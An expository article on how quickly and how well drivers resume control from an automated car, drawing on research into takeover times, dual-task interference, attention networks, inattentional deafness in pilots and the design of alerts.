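Average takeover times at UCL ranged from 3.1 seconds for people with nothing to do to 4.6 seconds for those playing Tetris on a handheld phone. At Loughborough, the range was 3.2 to 5.3 seconds. The fastest single response took 0.7 seconds, and the slowest, from someone reading a magazine, took 24.4 seconds. The researchers describe that time as longer than the range in earlier studies, but Eriksson and Stanton's slowest response took slightly longer.

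Some people took more than ten seconds, but the researchers don't report how many. They write in one place that many participants took far longer than that, and in another that most were within the ten-second limit. Magazine readers at UCL had a mean takeover time of 4.33 seconds and a median of 3.5 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, roughly one takeover in twenty would have taken longer than ten seconds.

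In phone trials, the same people tended to respond slowly whatever they had been doing. Even with no activity, a few drivers took as long as 15 seconds. Some of them may have been looking around before they took control, as a careful driver arguably should.

A fast takeover could be a bad sign for the same reason. The phone users at UCL would probably have taken longer if they had all stopped the film or game first. In other trials, people took over while still holding a pen or a cup, or kept eating the cotton balls used as popcorn.

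Few drivers checked their mirrors for long. Between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked at the road for 22 to 24 seconds on average and at the speedometer for just under two. They looked at the rear-view mirror for a quarter of a second and the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. At Loughborough, drivers looked at the phone, magazine or other item for 0.9 seconds, longer than at both mirrors together. Five people apparently never looked at a mirror in any of their drives.

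These figures fit the idea that drivers take control before they have a full picture, but they don't show that the phone was the cause. In the roadworks drives at UCL, people who had been doing nothing spent only about half a second looking at the two mirrors combined. They had no need to change lanes, and they may look at their mirrors just as little in their own cars. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record anyone's normal driving for comparison.

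The lack of a manual drive also makes the steering results hard to interpret. The researchers counted a lane deviation when the car strayed by more than half its width or its wheels crossed the white line. At UCL this happened in 57% of roadworks drives with no activity beforehand and in 46% of those after Tetris. At Loughborough it happened in 21% and 15%. The activities had no significant effect on lane deviations at either site.

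More than half of the drives by people who had just been sitting there included deviations, which suggests a problem with the simulator. Some UCL participants did complain that the steering felt too light or too stiff. Drivers at UCL took an average of 14 to 19 seconds to slow down for the roadworks, depending on the activity, compared with 3 to 5 seconds at Loughborough. Because the two simulators gave such different results, a settling time from only one simulator is a weak basis for a general rule.

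### How far the car travels

At 30 metres per second, or about 67 mph, these times correspond to long stretches of road.

| Time | Distance | What the experiments found at about this time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 90 m | A typical driver has made a first deliberate input |
| 8 s | 240 m | Drivers detect a hidden hazard about as well as manual drivers do |
| 20 s | 600 m | Judgements of other cars' relative speed are still improving |
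| 40 s | 1.2 km | Steering has levelled off in the slowest estimate |

The times in these rows do not all start from the same moment. Takeover time starts at the request, and the time needed to judge speed starts when a person first looks at the road. Merat and colleagues started timing when the automation switched off. Melnicuk and colleagues started after their ten-second countdown, so their longest settling time of 22 seconds ended 32 seconds after the warning began. At this speed, the car travels 960 metres in those 32 seconds, driving itself for the first part of that distance.

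The four times also overlap, because a driver can look at the traffic while reaching for the wheel and keep learning about the other cars while steering. Adding them would give a delay of 71 seconds, or more than two kilometres of driving, which none of these experiments found.

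## Can people consciously do two demanding tasks at once?

A driver who is still planning a Tetris move when the takeover request sounds has two tasks at once. Psychologists have studied how tasks interfere with each other since the 1930s, mostly using tasks much simpler than driving. Their experiments suggest that people can perceive several things at once but can usually choose only one response at a time. The second response is therefore delayed, but generally by less than a second, which can account for only a small part of the 7 to 40 seconds that drivers seem to need to understand the traffic and steer steadily.

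### Two signals in quick succession

In the standard experiment, people do two easy tasks that each need a fast response. They might hear a tone and say whether it is high or low, then see a coloured light and press the matching key. The experimenter varies the gap between the tone and the light. With a long gap, people respond to the light as fast as they would if it were their only task. With a short gap, they respond to the tone at about the usual speed but to the light more slowly. This delay grows as the gap shrinks, often by almost a millisecond for each millisecond taken off the gap.

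*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) credits Telford with first demonstrating this delay in 1931. Telford called it the psychological refractory period, by analogy with the moment after a neuron fires when it cannot easily fire again. The analogy is loose, because a neuron that receives a normal stimulus in that moment does not respond at all, whereas a person responds late.

The delay appears even when people answer one signal with a hand and the other with an eye movement, or one with the voice and the other with a foot, and even when one signal is a sound and the other a light. So it does not come from interference between the hands or between the senses. Surprise does not explain it either, at least when people have to choose between responses, because the delay persists when the gap between the signals is the same on every trial and almost disappears when people don't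 have to respond to the first signal.

### One choice at a time

In 1952, the psychologist A. T. Welford argued that the delay arises at the stage where people choose a response. Pashler sets out this idea as a testable model in which each task has three stages: perceiving the signal (A), choosing a response (B) and carrying it out (C). People can perceive the light while still dealing with the tone, and can answer the tone while choosing a response to the light. But they can choose only one response at a time, so stage B is the central bottleneck.

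A formula for the delay follows from this. Let 1 stand for the tone and 2 for the light, which comes S milliseconds after the tone. The person finishes choosing a response to the tone A1 + B1 after it sounds, and finishes perceiving the light S + A2 after the tone sounds. The choice about the light starts at the later of these two moments, and the response follows B2 + C2 after that. Response times run from the light and not from the tone, so the last step is to subtract S:

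RT2 = max(A1 + B1, S + A2) + B2 + C2 − S

Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds, the choice 200 and the response 100, so either task alone takes 400. If the tone and the light come together, the person has perceived the light after 100 milliseconds but is still choosing a response to the tone until 300, so the light task takes 600 milliseconds. If the light comes 50 milliseconds after the tone, the light task takes 550. With a gap of 200 or more it takes the usual 400, because the person has finished the choice about the tone by the time they have perceived the light.

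Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with a single teller. A customer who dawdles at the window delays the next one, but a customer who steps aside to count the money does not. Pashler and Christian tested this idea by having people answer the first signal with either one key press or three. The longer sequence took 489 milliseconds more to complete, but it delayed the spoken answer to the second signal by only 64 milliseconds. Pashler suggests that this small delay arose because people occasionally had to correct the sequence, which would have occupied the bottleneck again.

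The second customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly while waiting, without leaving the bank any later. The model's most distinctive prediction is that when the tasks overlap, making the second signal harder to see should add little or no time. Several experiments with dimmer lights supported this. Making the second choice harder should add the same amount of time whatever the gap between the signals. When McCann and Johnston made the choice harder by shuffling which key went with which shape, people took about 60 milliseconds longer at every gap.

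While people are choosing a response to one signal, they have to wait to choose a response to another. They also have to wait to recall the second word of a memorised pair, judge which of two boxes is slightly wider, or mentally rotate a letter. Simpler perception mostly does not have to wait. People could search for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone as they could afterwards. However, *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* (2020) cites experiments in which people identified the second signal less accurately if another image quickly replaced it.

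By this reasoning, a driver who is choosing a Tetris move can probably see brake lights come on but may have to wait a moment before deciding how to respond. The driver might also have to wait before judging whether a gap in the next lane is large enough, if that judgment resembles comparing the boxes.

### Braking while counting flashes

In *Central interference in driving* (2006), Levy, Pashler and Boer looked for the same delay in a driving simulator. Forty students followed a car and had to brake as soon as its brake lights came on. Occasionally they also had to report whether a tone or a flash of light had come once or twice, either aloud or by pressing a key on the steering wheel. According to *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, the students took 174 milliseconds longer to brake when the two tasks coincided than when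 the signals were 350 milliseconds apart. At 65 mph, a car travels about 16 feet in that time.

The students braked just as slowly when the extra task involved only listening and speaking, so keeping both hands on the wheel did not prevent the delay. The experiment is also a good test of whether the bottleneck affects familiar actions, because drivers have braked for brake lights many times. It is less useful for judging how much the delay matters on the road, because the students had to wait for the brake lights even when they could have slowed gradually, as a driver with a clear view normally would.

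The 174 milliseconds are about 6% of the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and a driver can lose more time than that by fumbling with a phone. Harder choices produce longer delays, but a delay can't outlast the choice that causes it. Someone who keeps playing a game makes one choice after another, though, and could keep delaying decisions about the road until the game ends.

*Multitasking* (2025), a study of simulated driving, notes that the refractory effect levels off once the signals are between 400 milliseconds and a second apart. But in experiments by Bock, Stojan and colleagues, a mixed series of other tasks kept slowing drivers' braking for up to 11.5 seconds. Switching between tasks, which separately impairs performance, may be the cause.

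### Tasks queuing in the brain

In *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, Yue, Newton and Marois (2025) looked for the bottleneck with a powerful 7-tesla brain scanner that took an image every 199 milliseconds, about ten times as fast as usual. The 26 participants had to move their eyes to one of eight positions depending on which of eight sounds they heard, and press one of eight buttons depending on which of eight colours they saw. The sound and the colour came either 300 or 1,500 milliseconds apart.

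People took 1,072 milliseconds to respond to the second signal with the long gap and 1,607 milliseconds with the short gap, a difference of 535 milliseconds. Their response to the first signal was only 32 milliseconds slower with the short gap. If people needed the same time to perceive each signal, the formula implies that the first choice took roughly 835 milliseconds, which is the 535-millisecond delay plus the 300-millisecond gap. That would leave less than a quarter of a second for perceiving the first signal and making the movement.

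Both tasks use many of the same frontal and parietal areas, known as the multiple-demand network because they are active in many kinds of effortful thought. A rise in activity there can't show which task a person is working on, so Yue and colleagues trained a program on scans of people doing one task at a time, until it could recognise the pattern of activity for each sound or colour and its response. They then used it to track the brain activity for both tasks when the tasks overlapped.

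In the frontal and parietal areas, the pattern for the first task appeared on time, but the pattern for the second peaked about 700 milliseconds later than when people did that task alone. In the hearing area, the pattern for a sound was not significantly delayed, even when the sound came second. Sensory processing for the two tasks therefore overlapped, but people made the choices one after the other, as the bottleneck model predicts. The second pattern tended to start later in people whose responses were delayed more, although the correlation was moderate (0.44).

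The results fit the model less well at the sensory and movement stages. When the sound came first, its pattern peaked earlier than usual, so the other task had some effect on the hearing area. Areas that control movement seemed to help choose the response as well as carry it out, which makes the boundary between stages B and C less clear. The evidence about the senses comes only from hearing, because the eye movements in the sound task also activated the visual areas.

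### Sharing capacity or choosing to queue

A delay in the second response does not prove that people make one choice at a time. Tombu and Jolicœur argued that people can make two choices at once but have to divide a limited capacity between them. In the worked example, when the signals coincide, equal sharing would double the time needed for each choice from 200 to 400 milliseconds. The response to the light would then take 600 milliseconds, as it does with a bottleneck, but the response to the tone would differ.

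| Gap between tone and light | Response to light, either model | Response to tone, bottleneck | Response to tone, equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 600 ms | 400 ms | 600 ms |
| 50 ms | 550 ms | 400 ms | 550 ms |
| 100 ms | 500 ms | 400 ms | 500 ms |
| 200 ms or more | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |

The same calculation for the scanner experiment suggests that equal sharing would have slowed the first response by 535 milliseconds, but it slowed by only 32. A sharing model can still reproduce this result if people gave about 94% of their capacity to the first task, though sharing that uneven is hard to distinguish from a queue.

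Meyer and Kieras proposed that people could make both choices at once but queue them as a strategy. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* (Otermans, Parton and Szameitat, 2021) explains one reason to do so: a person who handles two signals and two responses together may attach the wrong response to a signal, and finishing one task first removes this problem. If the queue is a strategy, people should be able to abandon it when they have a good reason to, whereas instructions and rewards should make no difference if it reflects how the mind is built.

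The evidence is mixed. Yue and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept doing tasks one at a time even though working in parallel would have been more efficient and earned them money. But *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* (Hirsch, Koch and Strobach, 2025) describes an effect that does not fit strict one-at-a-time processing. People are slower to press a left-hand key for the first signal if they will have to say "right" to the second. The word must already be partly active while they are choosing the key. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that several responses can become active together and only the final selection has to wait.

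The order in which people carry out the steps of two tasks may also vary from trial to trial. den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026), in *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, reanalysed EEG recordings from 24 people who reported the colour of a square and then the pitch of a tone. They trained a model to estimate when perception, choice and response began on each trial. When the square and the tone were 1,200 milliseconds apart, people nearly always finished the colour task before starting the tone task. At 300 milliseconds, the researchers found six different orders, and people differed in which ones they used most.

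People answered the colour question faster but less accurately when they dealt with it completely before starting on the tone. The average response time for the colour was almost the same at both gaps (567 and 571 milliseconds), so the averages had hidden these differences. Den Otter and colleagues conclude that no fixed architecture exists, which seems too strong. Their result is better evidence against a fixed order of steps than against a bottleneck that makes people choose one thing at a time. In five of the six orders, the choice about the colour began before the choice about the tone, which a bottleneck allows. The start times also don't show whether the two choices overlap, a question the researchers leave to later work.

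The dispute matters less for takeovers than for theory, because the second response is equally late in both columns of the table. Both accounts also leave out the effort of managing two tasks. Otermans and colleagues had 30 people memorise five to seven letters, do some quick tasks and then recall the letters in order. They recalled fewer letters when the quick tasks came in overlapping pairs than when they came one at a time. A driver who tries to finish a game while taking over may therefore forget something they have just seen in a mirror, although the study did not test this.

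### Does practice remove the limit?

People who practise two tasks together get much better at them, but Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach (2025) concluded that the underlying processes still did not run completely in parallel. Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg's *Psychology* (2026) describes their three experiments, in which people indicated the size of a circle with the right hand while saying whether a sound was high, medium or low. Participants practised for up to twelve days and became faster and more accurate. In some earlier studies, people who had practised did two tasks almost as well together as separately, and researchers took this as evidence that the brain can learn to work on both in parallel.

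A bottleneck can remain without causing any delay. Suppose perceiving the circle takes 100 milliseconds, perceiving the sound takes 150, and practice has cut the choice about the circle to 50. The choice about the circle ends just as the choice about the sound can begin, so neither task has to wait. If an unfamiliar set of circles raises the first choice to 150 milliseconds, the second is delayed by 100 milliseconds. This would explain why even small changes to the tasks made Schubert and colleagues' participants slower and less accurate.

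Much longer practice may do more. In *Extensive experience remodels neural task circuitry to increase automaticity of categorization* (2025; full paper published June 2026), Cox, Scholl and colleagues trained people to sort computer-generated cars into two arbitrary categories. They scanned participants' brains after about four hours of practice and again after about 16 more, by which time each person had completed about 30,000 trials. The study had only 11 participants, according to Particle.news' *Extensive Practice Rewires the Brain to Run Learned Tasks Without Frontal Control* (2026).

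At the first scan, sorting the cars activated the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is involved in deliberate decisions. By the second, an area of the temporal cortex that had responded to the cars' shapes was responding to their category. It had also become more closely connected with areas that control movement and less closely with the prefrontal cortex. Lehigh University's *The Brain's Shortcut to Mastering New Skills* adds that signals related to the category appeared within 200 milliseconds, apparently before the frontal areas had done much.

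Participants had also become better at sorting cars while monitoring coloured discs at the edge of the screen. Those whose link with the prefrontal cortex had weakened most tended to improve most. The senior author, Maximilian Riesenhuber, calls this "true multitasking" in Georgetown University's *Georgetown Researchers Show How Brain Rewires Itself To Enable True Multitasking* (2026).

The scans are good evidence that the work had moved to another part of the brain, but weaker evidence that people were making two choices at the same instant. A correlation among 11 people is imprecise, and someone who sorts cars very quickly has more time left for the discs even if they still do the two tasks one at a time. A more direct test would vary the gap between car and disc in small steps and measure both response times.

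The two studies therefore need not conflict. Schubert and colleagues gave people up to twelve days on a pair of tasks and inferred a queue from their performance. Cox and colleagues gave people tens of thousands of trials on one task and found a new route for it. Practice may first speed up the choice until the queue causes no delay, and only later move the choice to a new route. *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation* (2025) lists shorter stages and bypassing the bottleneck as separate ways training can reduce the loss in performance from multitasking. In that study, people who had trained on two tasks together performed worse again when a third was added.

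An unexpected handback combines familiar actions with an unfamiliar decision. Holding a lane may well no longer pass through the bottleneck, just as sorting the cars no longer did, which would help explain why basic control of the car returns first. But a driver who looks up to find roadworks, a van alongside and a lorry behind has never practised that choice, let alone while turning away from that game. In this respect the driver is more like Schubert and colleagues' participants after the task had changed.

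Skill at combining one pair of tasks does not transfer well to other pairs. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people practised one pair of tasks and then switched to a completely new pair. They made fewer errors on one of the new tasks but otherwise benefited little from the practice.

Cox also notes that no amount of practice stops texting from taking drivers' eyes off the road. A takeover does not require anyone to do two things at once for long, though. Once the driver puts the phone down, only the driving has to pass through the bottleneck.

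### One choice and one conscious thought

The bottleneck experiments measured when people pressed keys and spoke. They don't show that people can have only one conscious thought at a time, although they are often taken to, because a person could be aware of both the tone and the light and still have to wait before answering one of them. People can also act without being aware of deciding to, as a practised driver can when steering around a bend.

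Global workspace theory gives a reason to think that conscious thought also proceeds one item at a time. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* summarises the theory as follows. Separate parts of the brain process information unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace", a network of long-range connections between frontal and parietal areas that makes it available to the rest of the brain. Information that enters the workspace suppresses competing information, so people experience a stream of thoughts rather than many at once.

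The workspace occupies roughly the same brain areas where Yue and colleagues saw tasks queue, a resemblance they note. This overlap is weak evidence for the plausible idea that one mechanism limits both choice and awareness, because areas that are highly active during many different tasks will appear in many experiments.

Workspace theory did not do well in its largest test. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate consortium (2025) tested 256 people after agreeing on predictions with supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory. Participants looked at clearly visible images that stayed on the screen for varying times. Workspace theory predicts a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, known as ignition, when an image disappears and the content of consciousness changes, but the researchers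 generally did not find one. The prefrontal cortex also carried only limited information about some aspects of what people were seeing.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive equipment is an unlikely explanation, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the images appeared. The consortium did not declare workspace theory false, though, and the theory's supporters have published their own interpretation of the data. A central prediction of the rival integrated information theory also failed. The experiment did not set out to test whether two thoughts can be conscious at the same time, and the results don't settle that question. They do mean that workspace theory can't yet serve as independent proof that it is impossible.

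### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues for a narrow limit on different grounds. It estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second, a hundred million times as much.

Zheng and Meister's simplest example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second. They also consider people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5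 seconds, which works out to about 11.8 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister argue that people's impression of seeing far more than this at a glance is partly an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, but people find detail wherever they look, so they assume they could see it all along. If this is right, a driver who glances up from a phone may feel that they have seen the whole road when they have seen only a small part of it clearly.

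The figure of 10 bits per second is still much less exact than it sounds. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity of cognitive control, which selects what to attend to, at 3 to 4 bits per second. Several of Zheng and Meister's examples also come from champions at unusual skills. Their estimates count only what affects success at the task, so they leave out a typist's posture and the force of each keystroke.

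A low rate also does not imply that people handle only one task at a time. Someone who handled 10 bits per second could in principle be handling five from each of two tasks. Zheng and Meister ask why people can think about only one thing at a time, but their measurements are of how much information people process. Evidence that people handle tasks in turn has to come from experiments like Telford's and Yue's.

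The rate also doesn't explain how long drivers need to understand the traffic. In the video-clip experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people had to report the lane, distance and relative speed of up to six cars. Three lanes and three speed categories give nine combinations, or about 3.2 bits per car. If people could tell apart ten distances, that would add 3.3 bits per car, making about 39 bits for six cars. At 10 bits per second, this would take about four seconds. Yet people's judgements of speed were still improving after 12 seconds, probably more because the speed differences between the cars were small than because of any limit on how fast people process information.

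## What breaks into attention, and when does an alert fail?

If people can choose only one response at a time, they need a way to drop a task when something more urgent comes up. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Herbert Simon (1967) worked out what this would take. He treated the mind as a processor that handles only a few familiar items in any tenth of a second. Such a mind can still serve several goals by queuing them. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat, because hunger sets in long before starvation.

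A queue does not work for a goal with a close deadline, such as getting out of the way of a falling branch. Simon concluded that people need an interrupt system. They have to keep noticing what is going on around them while they work, either in parallel with the task or by checking very often, and what they notice must be able to stop the task and start another. He thought this system explained much of what people call emotion. A sudden loud noise makes a person drop one goal for another, and the racing heart and fear follow from that.

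Learning changes what interrupts people. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, whereas a skilled cyclist can manage both. A sound can gain the power to interrupt, as the noise of approaching aircraft does for a trained soldier, but signals that people meet often tend to lose it. A signal that persists can also do harm, because it keeps interrupting the response to itself. Cockpit alarms may have this effect. Many pilots react to one by looking for a way to silence it before they work out what it means, according to Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues (2015), in *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?*

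### How people differ from a processor

Computers have interrupts too. When someone presses a key, for example, the processor stores its place in the current program and the numbers it is working on, then runs a short routine to deal with the key press. It then restores everything and carries on exactly where it left off. Simon's account is similar up to this last step, but he wrote that people may either resume the interrupted task or abandon it. Those who resume it don't get back an exact copy of what was in their mind. A Tetris player who looks up for a few seconds may have to work out again where the next piece should go, even if the game was paused.

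The comparison is weaker still for a handback, because the task has changed by the time the driver returns to it. An interrupt can start the driver's return to driving, but the driver has no stored state to restore, since even a perfect memory of the traffic would be useless after ten minutes of reading, when those cars have gone.

People also differ from processors in that they overlook some interruptions. A programmer can make an interrupt wait while a critical piece of code runs, but the processor does not overlook it. Simon expected people to be less sensitive to interruption the harder they were pursuing a goal, and brain scans have since suggested how concentration might reduce that sensitivity.

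### Two attention networks

In 2002, the neuroscientists Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman proposed that two brain networks direct attention. The dorsal network, towards the top of the brain on both sides, helps people select what they are looking for, such as a friend's face in a crowd. The ventral network, lower down and mostly on the right, responds to important events that a person is not attending to, such as a siren while they read a newspaper. In the original model, the ventral network was a "circuit breaker" that interrupted the dorsal network so that attention could move to the new event.

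*The Reorienting System of the Human Brain* (Corbetta, Patel and Shulman, 2008) revised much of this. The ventral network responds more to how important an event is than to how conspicuous it is. In one experiment, a red square among green ones drew people's attention although it was irrelevant to their task, and it activated only the dorsal network. In another, people identified red letters in the middle of a screen while other letters appeared around the edge. The letters at the edge activated a central part of the ventral network when they were red, but not when they were green.

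Concentration also suppresses the ventral network. Its activity fell while people searched a rapid stream of letters for an occasional digit, and it fell further before digits they detected than before those they missed. Suppression therefore seems to help with the task, but it may also make people miss other things. Part of the network became less active as people had to remember more objects, and a separate test showed that a heavier memory load made people worse at detecting something unexpected. A driver absorbed in a game may be in a similar state.

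The ventral network may even be too slow to be a circuit breaker. Dorsal areas respond to a visual target after roughly 130 to 170 milliseconds, and ventral areas after 300 to 400. Corbetta and his co-authors warn that these figures come from experiments that are hard to compare. Also, magnetic pulses that disrupt ventral areas can impair reorienting as early as 90 to 120 milliseconds after a target appears. But Corbetta and his co-authors think the dorsal network and structures deeper in the brain probably start the shift.

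Tosoni, Capotosto and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging evidence supporting a dual-network architecture for the control of visuospatial attention*, describe the ventral network's role as a general reset. In one study they review, after a cue to shift attention, people's brain rhythms changed first in both networks, then for longer in the dorsal network alone. The size of this later change was related to how well people did. The order of events is still uncertain, but this hardly matters for takeovers, because the measured delays are all under half a second and drivers need many seconds to understand the traffic.

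### Does a striking signal capture attention by itself?

Psychologists have argued for over 30 years about whether a conspicuous signal captures attention automatically. In four experiments reported in *Involuntary covert orienting is contingent on attentional control settings*, Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992) had people look for a target on a screen just after a cue had flashed, sometimes in the wrong place. If the cue captured attention, people would be slower to find a target somewhere else. A cue that appeared suddenly did slow them when they were looking for a target that also appeared suddenly, but not when they were looking for a target of a different colour. The researchers concluded that a signal captures attention only when it shares a feature that people need for their task.

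Their opponents rely on a different test, described in *Signal suppression makes search less effortful*. People look for a diamond among circles, and take longer to find it when one circle has a unique colour, even though colour is irrelevant. This suggests that the odd circle captures attention automatically. Critics reply that people may have been looking for anything that stood out, which would include the odd circle.

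Researchers from several sides of the dispute have since moved towards a compromise. In *Progress toward resolving the attentional capture debate*, they describe evidence that a conspicuous object always produces a signal that competes for attention, but that people can suppress this signal before it captures their attention. *The Attentional Capture Debate* argues that this does not settle the matter, because people often attend to conspicuous objects even while trying to ignore them.

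Sudden events may be a special case. According to *Novel tests of capture by irrelevant abrupt onsets*, they can capture attention whatever a person is looking for, but mainly when they are rare, because people quickly get used to them. People can reduce their reflexive eye movements towards sudden events but can't eliminate them.

Under either theory, a takeover request should get the driver's attention, because it is sudden, rare and relevant to the driver. The theories differ more about warnings the driver has no reason to expect. Neither is much help in designing a small icon, though, because people in these experiments were already facing the screen where the signal appeared. The drivers who missed the icon in Favaro and colleagues' test may have been looking elsewhere.

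### Alarms that busy pilots do not hear

People can also miss something right in front of them. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999, people watched a video and counted the passes made by one of two basketball teams. About half failed to notice an unexpected figure, such as someone in a gorilla suit, walking through the game.

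People absorbed in a task can fail to notice an alarm, even though they can hear it wherever they are looking. This is called inattentional deafness. *The unnoticed zoo* recounts an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy visual task, but only seven did during a harder one. Other researchers later failed to find the effect in four experiments that used listening tasks, so how much there is to perceive may matter less than that result suggests.

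In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a simulator, with an alarm sounding during each. All the pilots responded to the alarm in calm conditions, but 11 (39%) did not report it or react properly when they were also dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The alarm signalled a problem with the landing gear, and some pilots tried to land without the wheels down, according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014).

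When the windshear landing came first, 36% of pilots noticed the alarm during it, compared with 79% of those who had already heard the alarm in calm air. (These percentages imply 12 misses, one more than the abstract gives.) With about 14 pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result suggests that drivers should hear a takeover request in easy conditions before they need to respond to one in traffic.

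Dehais and colleagues' results don't show exactly what went wrong. A pilot may have heard the alarm and forgotten it while struggling with the aircraft, or decided that the wind mattered more. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* (Callan, Gateau and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of brain activity in 13 pilots flying a real light aircraft. For about an hour, the pilots listened to some 900 chirps and pressed a button on the control stick whenever they heard the rarer of two kinds. Meanwhile, an instructor had them navigate to a grass airstrip, fly low circuits and respond to simulated engine failures.

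The pilots responded to 62% of the target chirps on average, with individuals ranging from 35% to 84%. When they responded, they took an average of 0.79 seconds, so the average response time can be short even when pilots miss many alerts completely. The true miss rate may be lower than 38%, because the researchers excluded five other people, some of them for missing too few chirps to analyse. The chirps also had no consequences for the flight, so pilots may have given them less priority than a real alarm.

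Within about a quarter of a second of a chirp, pilots' brain activity differed between chirps they missed and chirps they detected. After missed chirps, the response in the first tenth of a second was weaker, and the rhythms that followed were less consistent from one chirp to the next. Such an early difference makes it less likely that pilots heard every chirp clearly and then chose to ignore some.

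Giraudet and colleagues asked students to judge from instruments whether a landing was possible while listening for an alarm tone. In the harder condition, the students missed more than 31% of the alarms. Their early brain response to the tone was normal, but a later response that reflects attention was much smaller. The students could not report an alarm until they had answered the question about the landing, so they may have heard some of the missed alarms and then forgotten them.

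Miss rates vary too much between tasks to use any of these figures as an estimate for drivers. In *Inattentional Deafness in Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, people failed to report only 4.6% of alarms. The pilots were also dealing with windshear, which is much harder to ignore than a magazine a driver might be reading. A driver absorbed in a fast game or a difficult phone call may be the closest comparison to them.

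Alarms can be made harder to miss. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) tested harsh, rasping alarms and found that they helped under high workload. Université Laval describes another approach, in which the Toulouse researchers briefly blank the display a pilot is staring at. A car could do something similar by pausing a film or game when it issues a takeover request, if it can control the device. That would also help drivers like those in the Department for Transport experiment who left a game running while they drove.

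### False alarms

People may also hear an alarm and doubt it. Pilots stop trusting a system that gives many false alarms, especially when they are busy, which Giraudet and colleagues call the cry-wolf effect. In a 1990s experiment, James Bliss and colleagues varied the share of genuine alarms from 25% to 75% while people worked on another task. Most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine.

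Responding to only some alarms to save effort works badly if people can't tell which ones are genuine. Someone who responds to a random quarter of all alarms will miss about three quarters of the genuine ones. If missing a genuine alarm would be disastrous, it is better to respond to every alarm.

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a car checks once a minute whether it needs the driver, and wrongly issues a takeover request once in every 1,000 checks. In 100 hours it makes 6,000 checks and about six false requests. If it needs the driver only once in that time, six out of seven requests will be false. The designer can make the system less sensitive, but then some genuine requests will come late or not at all.

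A genuine request can also look like a false alarm, as it may have to the Stanford drivers who were warned before they could see the roadworks. An earlier request gives drivers more time but makes them more likely to see no reason for it when they look up. Giving the reason in the request might help keep this from eroding their trust.

### What an alert leaves out

Gold and colleagues found that an effective alert can move a driver's eyes within about half a second. But if the alert is a tone with only one meaning, the driver learns only that they have to take over. If a system had eight different alerts for eight equally likely problems, each would carry three bits of information. The lanes, distances and relative speeds of six nearby cars come to about 39 bits by the estimate in the previous section, and the driver has to get nearly all of that by looking.

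An alert can also draw drivers' eyes to the wrong place. In Pipkorn's study, drivers looked first at the instrument cluster. A head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, might bring their eyes back to the road sooner, but a driver looking down at a phone may not see it.

In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) had 29 people type or do a visual search task on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. They compared takeover requests shown in the driver's line of sight with requests shown on a second tablet to the right of the steering wheel. In another experiment, 37 people had time budgets of 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. Gomaa and colleagues recommend a head-up display and a longer time budget in complex surroundings with no immediate hazard, and a head-down display with a shorter budget for hazards in simple surroundings.

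These recommendations are best treated as ideas to test. The two experiments covered many combinations of task, road and request, with few people for each. They compared fixed settings but didn't test a system that switches between them. Drivers took control by pressing a button, so their response times don't measure how soon they understood the scene.

The hazard a driver faces may matter more than what they were doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over for either a pedestrian or a crash scene after having a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. Drivers' manoeuvres took longer and varied more for the pedestrian than for the crash scene, while the conversation and memory task had a smaller effect. A conversation leaves a driver's eyes and hands free, so the experiment probably understates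 the effect of a phone. Still, it suggests that knowing the type of hazard could be useful, since a pedestrian may keep walking, stop or turn back, whereas a crashed car usually stays where it is.

Azimi and colleagues' comparison does not show whether telling drivers the type of hazard helps. Neither do the takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected for alerts showing a hazard's location. A fairer test would count how often drivers brake or change lanes correctly with and without the extra information.

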